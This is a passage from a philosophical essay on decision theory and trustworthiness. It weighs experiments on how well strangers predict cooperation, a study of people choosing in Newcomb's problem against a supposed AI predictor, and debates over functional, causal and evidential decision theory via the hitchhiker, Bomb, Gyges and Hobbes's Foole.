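Gauthier's argument requires people to be translucent, but he says little about what would make them so. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions such as sympathy and gratitude lead people to be generous even when it isn't in their interest, and that these emotions show in the face and manner in ways that are hard to fake. Someone who would feel terrible about betraying you forgoes the gains from cheating even when she could do it safely, but others like her can recognize her and choose her as a partner.

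Suppose a talker can make himself look exactly like a keeper, but doing so lowers his payoff by *k*. He then hears secrets at the keeper's rate and averages 13h − k. With a hit rate of 0.8 that is 10.4 − k, against 8 for a keeper, so a faking talker does better than a keeper if *k* is less than 2.4. With a false rate of 0.5, an undisguised talker averages 6.5, so he gains by faking if *k* is less than 3.9. If *k* is between 2.4 and 3.9, talkers fake but still end up worse off than keepers. If *k* is above 3.9, they don't fake, and your friend's impressions stay reliable.

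Signals of cooperation need not stay harder for defectors to give than for cooperators. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, point out that if natural selection favours cooperators whom others can recognise, it will also favour any mutation that lets a defector give the same signals as easily as a cooperator does. They cite a model in which unconditional defectors can invade even a population whose members feel guilt and have some skill at prediction. An arms race between better fakers and warier judges might instead settle into frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* adds that either side could gain some advantage in such a race.

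Game theorists who reject Frank's and Gauthier's view call it the transparent disposition fallacy and trace their objection back to Darwin. Their theory shows that people would have an incentive to fake reliable signals of disposition, but how much people give away in practice has to be measured.

### How well people predict each other

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the classic experiment in 1993. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. Everyone knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, and they could make non-binding promises to cooperate. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, three times Gauthier's. Each player then predicted what the other two would do. The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had good reason to seem friendly first.

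Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more studies of the same kind and pooled them with the original and two earlier replications, one by Brosig and one by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt. They measured accuracy by the odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. Guessing gives an odds ratio of 1. If she predicts cooperation from cooperators at a rate of 0.8 and from defectors at a rate of 0.5, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4.

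| | People | Predictions | Conversation beforehand | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
| All six studies | 702 | 1,368 | 10 to 30 minutes, groups of 2 to 4 | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

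The pooled effect is real but small, and the studies differ by far more than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that Study 1 failed because its groups were larger, which left less time to judge each person. In Study 3 the players later found out what the others had done, so concern for reputation may have influenced the results; without that study the pooled figure is 1.99. The researchers also left out players who had announced that they would defect, which lowers the estimates because the partners of such players predicted correctly in every known case.

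The effect seems to depend on people knowing about the game beforehand. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three strangers and only then told them about the game, whose payoffs were again proportional to Gauthier's. Players cooperated in 66% of their decisions, and their guesses about each other were no better than chance, though each correct guess earned a dollar. Four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to selfishness, such as crossing the arms and touching the face, had no predictive value here. Two other groups watched the conversations on video, and only the group that did not yet know about the game came close to beating chance.

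Manson and colleagues observe that when the game is announced beforehand, the task becomes spotting liars rather than defectors. If so, the earlier studies show that people can often tell whether a promise is sincere, which is a narrower skill than judging a stranger's character from casual conversation. The evidence on unannounced games is mixed. In an experiment by DeSteno and colleagues, strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's play in a surprise game better than strangers who had chatted online. Your friend, who watched your face while she hinted at a secret, is closer to the announced game, while someone who confides in you based on an evening's small talk is closer to the surprise one.

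Brosig's data and Study 1 of Sparks and colleagues both included players who knew each other, but too few to show whether friends of ten years predict each other much better than strangers do. The few acquainted pairs in Brosig's data predicted each other perfectly. In Study 1, acquainted players were right 70% of the time, but chance alone would have given 74.5%, because so many players cooperated and so many predicted cooperation.

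### Comparing the measurements with the thresholds

An odds ratio determines the hit rate only if the false rate is known. For the secret, the pooled odds ratio of 2.19 gives these results.

| False rate | Hit rate | Keeper's average | Talker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

Keeping secrets is the better choice if people confide in talkers less than about 57% of the time. At a false rate of 0.5, the advantage is narrow and falls within the statistical uncertainty, since keepers would get only 5.7 at the low end of the interval and 7.8 at the high end. Sparks and colleagues also found that players predicted cooperation too often, which raises the false rate and makes the bottom row more realistic than the top one. With stakes of 10 and 3, then, strangers can tell about enough about each other in half an hour to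 make the choice a close call. With Newcomb's stakes, that accuracy would be more than enough, since even the bottom row has a gap of 0.14 and only 0.001 is needed.

Gauthier's condition is much harder to meet. It concerns mutual recognition, while the experiments measured one person's prediction of another, but the two are easy to connect for his payoffs. Cooperating always costs a player 1/3 and gives her partner 2/3, whatever the partner does. Suppose a conditional cooperator cooperates whenever she takes her partner for another of her kind, and count the occasions when one of them misreads the other. Working through the averages as before gives the same threshold for the two rates:

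h/f > 1 + 1/r

The ratio of the two rates is always smaller than the odds ratio, and approaches it only when players trust almost no defectors. An odds ratio of 2.19 therefore cannot produce the 3 to 1 ratio required in an evenly divided population. Even if nearly everyone were a conditional cooperator, players would have to mistake fewer than 8% of defectors for cooperators to reach the ratio required in that case. Studies 2 and 3 used less generous payoffs of $4, $2.25, $1.50 and $0, for which the general formula gives a required ratio of more than 5 to 1 in an evenly divided population.

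So strangers who meet briefly do not predict each other as accurately as Gauthier needs, although people in these experiments often cooperated anyway. They may have been following habits formed with people they would meet again. A defender of Gauthier could reply that real partners have more than half an hour and can ask around. That would help, but asking around relies on reputation, and Gauthier wanted an argument that works without it.

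The odds ratio also calls for caution because it measures only how often predictions and conduct went together, which could happen without anyone reading anyone's character. Most people in such games cooperate if they expect their partner to. After a good conversation, both players may therefore expect cooperation and cooperate, making both predictions correct. If one of them had privately decided to defect, her partner might not have noticed. A randomised test like the one suggested earlier for Newcomb's predictor would isolate how much predictions depend on the other player's decision. In most of this work, participants also only stated their predictions. Sparks and colleagues did not let players refuse a partner, so their data provide little evidence of how far a bad impression reduces anyone's opportunities.

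### When people believe that an AI has predicted them

The thresholds are also relevant to how people choose when they believe a prediction exists but don't know how accurate it is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave online participants a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem in experiments from February 2025 to March 2026. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed, but not how accurate the AI was.

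With these prizes the required accuracy is (3 + 1) / (2 × 3), or two thirds, far above the 0.5005 of the classic story. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 who played against a random picker wheel. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 45% of those who had only heard that an AI had made a prediction took only Box B, compared with 42% of those who had first chatted with the AI and 15.3% of those who played against a random generator.

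The participants in the second study guessed that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, and taking both is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. So a typical participant who applied EDT to her own estimate would have taken both boxes. The people who took only Box B gave similar estimates to those who took both. Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy cannot explain the choice alone, and that people must also differ in how firmly they connect their choice with the AI's prediction. Their best-fitting statistical model mixes causal and evidential reasoning, though it fits only slightly better than a purely evidential one.

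Some participants' own explanations suggest simpler causes. One expected the AI to think he was cautious, so he did the opposite and chose only Box B. But if the AI had thought he was cautious, it would have predicted that he would take both boxes and left Box B empty, so he would have given up the only dollar on offer. Between 15% and 26% of people also gave up the dollar when the prediction came from a random device, though no theory gives a reason to do so. The paper states that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour, but the comparison with the random device supports a figure between 15 and 30 percentage points.

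The program did not actually predict anyone's choice. In the first study it always "predicted" Box B alone, so its hit rate and false rate were both 1, and everyone who took only Box B got $3 when they could have had $4 by taking both boxes. In another study, with 201 participants and five rounds, the program gave the same prediction every time and players saw the result after each round. Where it always predicted both boxes, 30.6% still chose Box B alone in the last round, twice the share among people who had faced the random generator.

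People also behave this way when the forecaster is human. Naito and Shirado gave 303 participants written scenarios, such as whether to attend a second job interview when a first employer had already made its decision based on a forecast of whether they would attend. Participants gave up the extra benefit in 10.6% of cases with no forecast, 26.7% with a forecast by an AI and 36.6% with one by a human expert. In one scenario, a phone company had judged customers by their demographics and past data use, which turning down a free data coupon could hardly change. The experiments show that many people are drawn to the prediction-based argument, including in cases where its dependence premise is false.

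### How common such problems are

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, has argued that problems like Newcomb's are the norm in human life. People form impressions of each other within moments, from expressions and tones of voice that nobody fully controls, and they decide whom to hire, house or confide in partly on that basis. You are in a Newcomb-like situation whenever you reveal information about how you decide, and that information would have been different if you were going to act differently. The information can be very imperfect. Soares describes two acquaintances who act unreliably whenever it seems to benefit them, cannot hide it, and blame bad luck for the jobs they lose.

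One of his examples is a job interview. A candidate with a confident manner gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then speaks boldly or timidly. A candidate with a shy manner does not get it, and if she speaks boldly the panel laughs at her, which costs her $10. People who are going to be bold come in looking confident, and people who are going to be timid come in looking shy. Being bold pays when

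(h − f) × $100,000 > (1 − h) × $10,

where the rates are now the chances of looking confident if you will be bold and if you will be timid. A gap of 0.0001 is enough. Yet a causal decision theorist in the chair reasons that her manner is already set, that boldness can only cost her $10, and that she should mumble.

Rachael Briggs takes the opposite view in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, arguing that cases where decision theories disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by changing some other part of the description, without settling the dispute between the theories. The interview can probably be handled this way. Real panels listen to the answers before they decide, so speaking boldly helps to cause the offer, and CDT recommends it too. In the secret example, the description might leave out guilt. If guilt over betraying your friend reduces the value of passing the secret on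 by 4, to 9, while keeping it is worth 10, the theories agree again.

Soares and Briggs are largely counting different things. Soares counts situations in which information about your decision leaks out, while Briggs counts those in which the choice of theory makes a difference. Soares grants that CDT works well enough in many of his cases, because the leak changes too little or because honour and reputation already lead people to choose well. Both counts can be right, but Briggs's is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction-based justification.

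The figures for the secret show why disputed cases are scarce. Under CDT, you should keep quiet anyway if talking has more than a 0.3 chance of losing you an equally good secret later. And if your friend's hit rate is less than 1.3 times her false rate, no theory gives you a prediction-based reason to keep quiet. The disputed cases are therefore those where she predicts you well and is unlikely to find out that you talked or to matter to you afterwards. The people who can predict you best are presumably those who see you often, but they are also the most likely to hear what you did and to have something to offer next time. Strangers you will never meet again are unlikely to matter to you afterwards, but the experiments suggest that they predict you only a little better than chance.

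The reasoning still applies in some cases, such as when a landlord interviews you for an hour before renting you a room abroad, or when a driver decides from your face whether to give you a lift in return for money that you could later refuse to pay. Even in these cases, much depends on timing. Suppose you get into the car intending to pay, and on the way someone gives you a clever argument for keeping your money. Your face at the roadside could not have reflected an argument you had not yet heard. The driver would have read you correctly as you were then, and would have stopped for you anyway.

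## Choosing when you already know what was predicted

The secret example is harder than Newcomb's problem because you learn the forecast before you choose. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box can still be evidence that the money is in it. But your friend has already told you the secret, so nothing you do now can be evidence about whether she would.

### What each theory recommends once you have been told

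Under CDT you pass the secret on, for 13 instead of 10, leaving aside reputation and other future effects. EDT agrees, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because you know that she told you:

P(told | you keep it, told) = P(told | you pass it on, told) = 1

FDT recommends keeping the secret. Its calculation treats your friend's decision last Monday as if it would change to match yours, even though you remember what it was. With the earlier rates of 80% for keepers and 50% for talkers, this gives 8 for keeping the secret and 6.5 for telling it.

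Updateless choice reaches the same verdict in a different way. It means following the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. A policy is a rule that gives an act for each thing you might observe. Wei Dai proposed an early version, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also compares policies, but their paper compares single acts because the difference doesn't affect its examples.

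When you choose this way, what you learn still guides your act, but it doesn't change the probabilities you use to judge the policy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, and has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to go on ordering avocado. Demski replies that the best policy, judged beforehand, was to order whichever she turned out to like, so she orders hummus.

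Taking this earlier standpoint leads you to keep the secret only if you also let your friend's expectation vary with your choice. Suppose you forget whether she told you, but still treat her decision as fixed, with probability *p* that she did. Passing the secret on is then worth 13*p* and keeping it is worth 10*p*, so you would still pass it on.

| | Given that she told you | As if you did not yet know |
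|---|---|---|
| Her decision stays fixed | Pass it on: 13 against 10 (CDT) | Pass it on: 13p against 10p |
| Her decision can vary with yours | Pass it on: 13 against 10 (EDT) | Keep it: 8 against 6.5 (FDT, UDT) |

Christiano's rule is updateless, not simply evidential. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, he says he decides "as if I did not yet know" whether the other person would share something. An ordinary evidential decision theorist can't do this, because it means setting aside evidence she has. Christiano says that he uses updateless decision theory (UDT). Someone can take one box in Newcomb's problem because it would be good news without accepting his rule.

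### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure as the secret but higher stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you are dying in the desert with no money on you. A driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. You say you will pay, she believes you, and now you are standing at the cash machine.

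CDT recommends walking away without paying, since paying costs $1,000 and brings you nothing. EDT recommends the same, because you already know that you are in the city. But people who follow either theory and foresee that they won't pay can't honestly promise to, so the driver nearly always leaves them behind. People who follow FDT or UDT pay. If survival is worth $1,000,000 and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, someone who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 beforehand, and someone who would not can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

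A much worse judge of character would be good enough here. For the secret, your friend's hit rate had to be more than 1.3 times her false rate. Here the hit rate only has to be more than $1,000,000 / $999,000, or about 1.001, times the false rate.

It is less clear whether FDT pays an ordinary human driver. One comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a defence of FDT, says it does not, because the driver goes by facial expressions and runs nothing like your decision procedure. Another suggests that the driver may still predict quite well what a human trying to follow FDT will do. An updateless chooser who reasons evidentially can avoid this dispute. To justify paying, this chooser only needs drivers to rescue payers more often than non-payers, but then has EDT's trouble with the smoking lesion.

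Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hitchhiker's choice equivalent to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. If you do see both full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, and FDT recommends taking only the million. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since dying of thirst is vivid and cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. The second explanation weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for FDT, because someone can pay out of gratitude without caring what the driver predicted.

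An evidential decision theorist also expects less money when the boxes are transparent. She takes one box when they are opaque and expects $990,000. If she could see inside, she would take both, the predictor would foresee this, and her expectation would fall to $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice would recommend paying to avoid accurate information.

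### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show where this reasoning can lead. You face two open boxes and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs you $100. Left is free, but if it holds a bomb, taking it will set off the bomb and burn you slowly to death.

A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which of two boxes, Left or Right, you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left you a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life and are the last person in the universe. Nobody will ever predict you again, so you have no reputation to protect.

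CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, FDT recommends Left. We can see why by comparing the average costs of the two policies before the predictor makes her forecast, where D is the dollar value to you of avoiding this death.

Always Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Always Right: $100

Always taking Left is better unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Someone who put D at $10 million would, by not taking Left, give up $100 to avoid an expected loss of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. People run far greater risks when they drive across town to save $100.

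The critics accept this calculation but deny that it bears on your choice. The figure of 10⁻²⁴ was the chance that someone who takes Left would find a bomb there, and you already know there is one. You will burn to death if you take Left and lose $100 if you take Right.

### The case against burning

MacAskill bases the objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. Applying this principle doesn't require a theory of expected utility, and he thinks every decision theory should respect it. He expects the reply that nobody should be completely certain about the world, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well. He finds FDT's verdict here less plausible than the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT.

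The principle also implies that the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 and that you should pass on the secret. Several commenters on MacAskill's critique take this as a reason to reject the principle, since nobody would believe a promise from someone known to follow it if she would later gain by breaking her word. MacAskill can accept the consequence, because he distinguishes the right act from the right sort of person to be.

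Schwarz objects that FDT counts benefits you can no longer choose. He says that for a victim of blackmail, not being blackmailed "isn't on the table." Likewise, once your friend has told you her secret, you can keep it or pass it on, but you can't choose whether to have heard it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have heard a secret, those who pass it on do better than those who keep it. Keepers do better only if you also count how often each group hears secrets. He thinks it is reasonable to count this to the extent that it results from a person's own dispositions, but FDT goes further. Suppose you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had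 advised against having children, you might not exist, and you are glad that you do. So FDT tells you to have children, even though you already exist, and its followers end up more miserable than followers of CDT.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* recounts that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the attack in 2026, arguing that FDT is ill defined and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Critics can also make their point with a case that doesn't depend on a rare prediction error. Imagine that everyone falls asleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if she expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later. You have now been awake for thirty years. Under FDT you should cut off your leg, and in this case people who follow FDT nearly always end up having to do it. A defender can answer that this is the hitchhiker's bargain with a larger sacrifice, a leg in exchange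 for thirty years of life. The critic replies that you have already had the thirty years and won't lose them by keeping your leg.

### Judging the policy instead of the act

Defenders of FDT reply that critics judge a good policy by its one bad result. Demski, answering MacAskill, compares the person who burns to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and can't fairly complain that the bet was foolish. Another commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, says that condemning FDT over Bomb is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

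These comparisons leave out the point in dispute, because the gambler and the passengers chose before the outcome and had no choice left afterwards, whereas in Bomb you choose after the outcome. The same commenter gives a closer comparison, in which a gambler has lost and could leave without paying. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and lose $1 if you don't, but she will pay your winnings only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. You call heads and the coin lands tails. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should keep your dollar. But a policy of paying is worth an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

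Most people would probably pay, but they have agreed to a bet, which is a reason to pay under ordinary morality. Under FDT, you should pay even if you never agreed to anything, as long as the predictor would have rewarded you for being willing to.

Demski also states the disagreement in terms of game theory. UDT selects the plan with the best expected result from the start of the game. CDT also requires the plan to be best from each later point onwards, which is called subgame optimality. If chance alone determines which point you reach, a plan that is best from the start is also best at every point you might reach. The two requirements conflict when the probability of reaching a point depends on what you would do there, as in the cases of the secret, the hitchhiker and Bomb.

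Both sides can be right about the results they cite. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene explains this by treating decision problems as imaginary experiments. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes makes people $1,000 richer. If she varies the decision theory people follow and lets the predictor respond, those whose theory leads them to take one box end up far richer. Each experiment correctly measures a causal effect. Greene favours the second and places it in a tradition that includes Gauthier, who held that a disposition is rational if no other would lead its holder to make more rewarding choices.

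MacAskill accepts both results without giving up CDT. His "global" version of CDT separately assesses acts, characters, rules and anything else that has effects. Under it, you should become the sort of person who pays the driver, even though paying her is the wrong act. On this view, FDT is about what sort of agent to be and does not compete with CDT over acts. Demski replies that this separation is awkward for CDT, because an agent using CDT or EDT who had to choose a procedure for handling many of these problems in future would choose FDT instead, while an agent using FDT would keep it.

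That is a good reason to want to be a follower of FDT before the predictions start. It is weaker evidence that FDT is right about which act to choose, because which theory's followers do best depends on who hands out the rewards. MacAskill points out that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to adopt another theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers that for every imaginary world that punishes one theory, there is a matching one that punishes its rival. It concludes that theories should be compared only on fair problems, in which predictors respond to what you would choose and not to the theory behind it. The matching worlds cancel out only if they are equally likely, but real people do seem to care more about what you will do than about your decision theory.

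The predictor in Bomb is fair, though, so an appeal to fairness doesn't settle that case. Someone who knew she would face Bomb would want to be a person who takes Left. The defender of FDT thinks this gives her a reason to take Left when she sees the bomb, while the critic thinks it gave her a reason to change herself earlier, which no longer applies. Each side accepts the other's figures, so the disagreement can't be settled by calculation.

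### Whether you might be the simulation

Another reply is that you can't be sure you are the person the note was written for. The predictor simulated you, and if the simulation was good enough, it had the same thoughts in front of the same boxes. If you are the simulation, taking Left burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

The best policy depends on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. Suppose it saw no bomb and no note. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor leaves that box empty, and you pay $100 only if the predictor makes a mistake, at an average cost of 10⁻²² dollars. This beats both policies compared earlier. As one comment on MacAskill's critique points out, UDT then recommends taking Right when you see the bomb, as the critics do.

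Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the predictor asked what you would do on reading that she had predicted Right. In that case the simulation read the same note, and you might be the simulation. The same commenter thinks this reply still fails for someone who cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because she will vanish as soon as she makes it. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. So she takes Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. Another commenter answers that even a selfish person would commit to taking Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter replies that she made no such commitment.

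Where the reply succeeds, it doesn't favour FDT over CDT. A simulated choice causes the predictor to fill a box or leave it empty. If a causal decision theorist thought she had a 50% chance of being the simulation, and cared about the real person's money, she would also leave the $1,000 in the transparent boxes. She would be giving up a 50% chance of gaining $1,000 for a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000.

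The reply also works only if the predictor uses a simulation that you can't tell apart from yourself. Some defenders hold that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious. That might apply to the predictor in Bomb, but it doesn't apply to a friend who studied your face for a minute before telling you a secret. You can be sure you aren't a simulation in her mind, so this reply gives you no reason to keep quiet.

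### Whether a mistaken note discredits the predictor

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defence of FDT on the assumption that you and the predictor compute the same function. But if you take Left in Bomb after reading the note, your answer differs from hers. The usual link between your answers has then failed on the one occasion when you have to act, so you may reasonably wonder whether it was ever as strong as you were told.

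Suppose you know that you would take Left. Before reading the note, you thought there was a one in a million chance that the predictor was an ordinary one who errs 1% of the time. The ordinary predictor would produce this mistake with probability 10⁻², and the extraordinary one with probability 10⁻²⁴. After reading the note, the odds that she is ordinary are

(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) : 10⁻²⁴ = 10¹⁶ : 1

If you had any real doubt about the predictor to begin with, the mistaken note is overwhelming evidence that she is unreliable. A commenter on MacAskill's critique similarly says it is more likely that you have been misinformed about the predictor, and recommends choosing Right.

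An updateless chooser can't use the note in this way, because she judges her policy by the probabilities she had before reading it. Those probabilities include any doubt she had about the predictor's accuracy. If she gave a one in a million chance that its error rate was 1%, the average error rate rises from 10⁻²⁴ to about 10⁻⁸, and the value of D at which she should switch to Right falls from 10²⁶ dollars to $10 billion. If her doubt had been one in a thousand, the figure would be $10 million. A real person ought to have had at least that much doubt, because nobody could have tested a predictor often enough to establish an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. For most real people, then, every theory in dispute would recommend Right.

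That makes Bomb less alarming as practical advice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, which is about what FDT recommends when you know the error rate, as he stipulates you do. Another commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, which removes the horror and the temptation to misjudge tiny risks. FDT would then recommend knowingly paying $1,000 when you could pay $100, which still violates the same principle.

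### FDT as a theory of commitment

A 2026 proposal keeps FDT's advice but gives up the claim that the recommended acts are rational. All sides agree that binding yourself in advance can be beneficial, so you should resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. FDT then describes what that resolution covers, while decision theory remains the study of which acts are rational. At the cash machine, you pay because you bound yourself, and you need not believe that paying is in your interest or that it changes the past. You would take Left in Bomb for the same reason, though this would be terrible even by the proposal's own account.

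People may not be able to bind themselves just by making a resolution. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that if you resolve today to wash the dishes tomorrow, you will still have to decide tomorrow, and you can treat today's resolution as advice from someone else. But people do get up early because they resolved to the night before. A resolution strong enough to hold when $1,000 is at stake might still fail when you face a bomb. If so, the predictor would very probably have foreseen it, and your weakness of will would cost you only $100.

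A more serious difficulty is that a resolution can earn you trust only if you make it before the other person sizes you up. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that, under CDT, you would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any already under way. If your friend judged you on Monday and you made your resolution on Tuesday, the resolution didn't cause her to confide in you. Under FDT, you should still keep her secret, but the commitment view no longer gives you a causal reason to. You might apply the resolution to old secrets anyway, because a resolution without exceptions is easier to keep. Christiano makes a similar argument in *Integrity for consequentialists*, that behaving with integrity takes much less effort than calculating exactly when you can get away with less.

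Schwarz would change what people care about instead of how they choose. A grateful person who follows CDT will pay the driver, because she would rather pay than cheat someone who saved her life. Schwarz's ideal agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he considers this a minor drawback because such choices almost never arise. Caring enough about your friend works like the guilt in the earlier example, so keeping her secret is the right choice under every theory. You already cared about her on Monday, when she was looking at your face and deciding whether to tell you.

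## Choosing when nobody will find out

"Nobody will know" can mean that nobody will learn of an act afterwards, or that nobody could have foreseen it. People often think the first is enough to settle the question, because an opinion that nobody forms cannot hurt them. Suppose you are fairly sure that your friend will never learn whether you passed her secret on. She still judged whether she could trust you before she told you. If you find a wallet in an empty street, by contrast, nobody expected you to walk past it and nobody will see whether you keep the money.

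The table shows which reasons for behaving well still apply in each combination. It includes only reasons that depend on how other people respond to you. A penalty is any bad consequence of being found out, including lost trust.

| | Someone will find out | Nobody will find out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could foresee it | CDT: the penalty. EDT: the penalty, and the forecast if you don't yet know how it came out. FDT: the penalty and the forecast. | CDT: nothing. EDT: the forecast, if you don't yet know how it came out. FDT: the forecast. |
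| Nobody could foresee it | All three: the penalty. | All three: nothing. |

The forecast matters under FDT only if it depends on how you decide, and under EDT only if your choice is still evidence about it. The secret belongs in the top right cell. You already know the forecast, so only FDT gives you a reason to keep quiet. The wallet belongs in the bottom right cell, where a forecast can't justify a choice under any theory because nobody made one.

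You might still return the wallet because you care about its owner, which is a reason to return it in every case and under every decision theory. If you follow EDT or FDT, you might also reason that people who think like you find wallets too, perhaps including yours. This is the same argument as the one for cooperating with a copy of yourself, and it requires evidence that strangers reason as you do, but not a predictor.

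### The ring, the Foole and the knave

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon argues that people are just only because they can't safely be unjust. He says he doesn't believe this but wants to hear Socrates refute it. He tells of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who takes a ring from a corpse and discovers that turning it on his finger makes him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He claims that both would steal, kill and do as they liked, which would prove the argument.

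The ring hides Gyges's actions but not his character, and shrewder shepherds might not have chosen him as one of their messengers to the court. Glaucon deals with this by comparing a perfectly unjust man whom everyone believes to be just with a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. In the example of the secret, this means a hit rate of 0 and a false rate of 1, so the keeper hears nothing and gets 0, while the talker hears everything and gets 13.

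Glaucon's brother Adeimantus complains that parents and teachers recommend justice only for the sake of a good name, and he asks Socrates to defend justice without appealing to reputation. He also considers the objection that nobody can deceive the gods. He answers that there may be no gods, or that they may not care what people do, and that the poets, our only source on the gods, also say sacrifices can win them over.

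Adeimantus asks for a defence of justice that works even when everyone judges you wrongly. A prediction-based justification can't provide one, because its reason for keeping other people's secrets is that people who judge you correctly will reward you. Its defender can only reply that if character shows to some extent, a just man whom everybody thinks unjust will be unusual.

Thomas Hobbes addressed a similar challenge in "Of Other Laws of Nature", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). His opponent, the "Foole", holds that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits you, especially if the gain would put you beyond the reach of other people's blame and power. Hobbes restricts his answer to agreements that some authority can enforce, or where the other party has already done her part. The second condition holds once your friend has told you her secret, and when the hitchhiker is at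 the cash machine.

Hobbes first argues that if an act can be expected to ruin you, a lucky escape doesn't make it reasonable. He then argues that nobody can survive alone in a dangerous world. Allies will accept or keep someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive them only by mistake, and it isn't reasonable to rely on their mistakes. This covers both conditions in the table, because allies need foresight to turn the Foole away and detection to throw him out.

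The weak point in Hobbes's argument is his claim about other people's mistakes. The false rate measures how often people make them, and a talker who knows that your friend confides in half of all talkers can plan accordingly. The argument is strongest when exclusion would be fatal. If you gain 3 by breaking an agreement and would lose 10,000 by being excluded, any risk of exclusion above 0.03% makes breaking it a bad choice. If you would lose only 10, the risk has to be above 30%. Hobbes also assumes that whoever breaks an agreement declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so. Someone who breaks it in secret makes no such declaration, so his allies could have protected themselves only by foreseeing what he would do.

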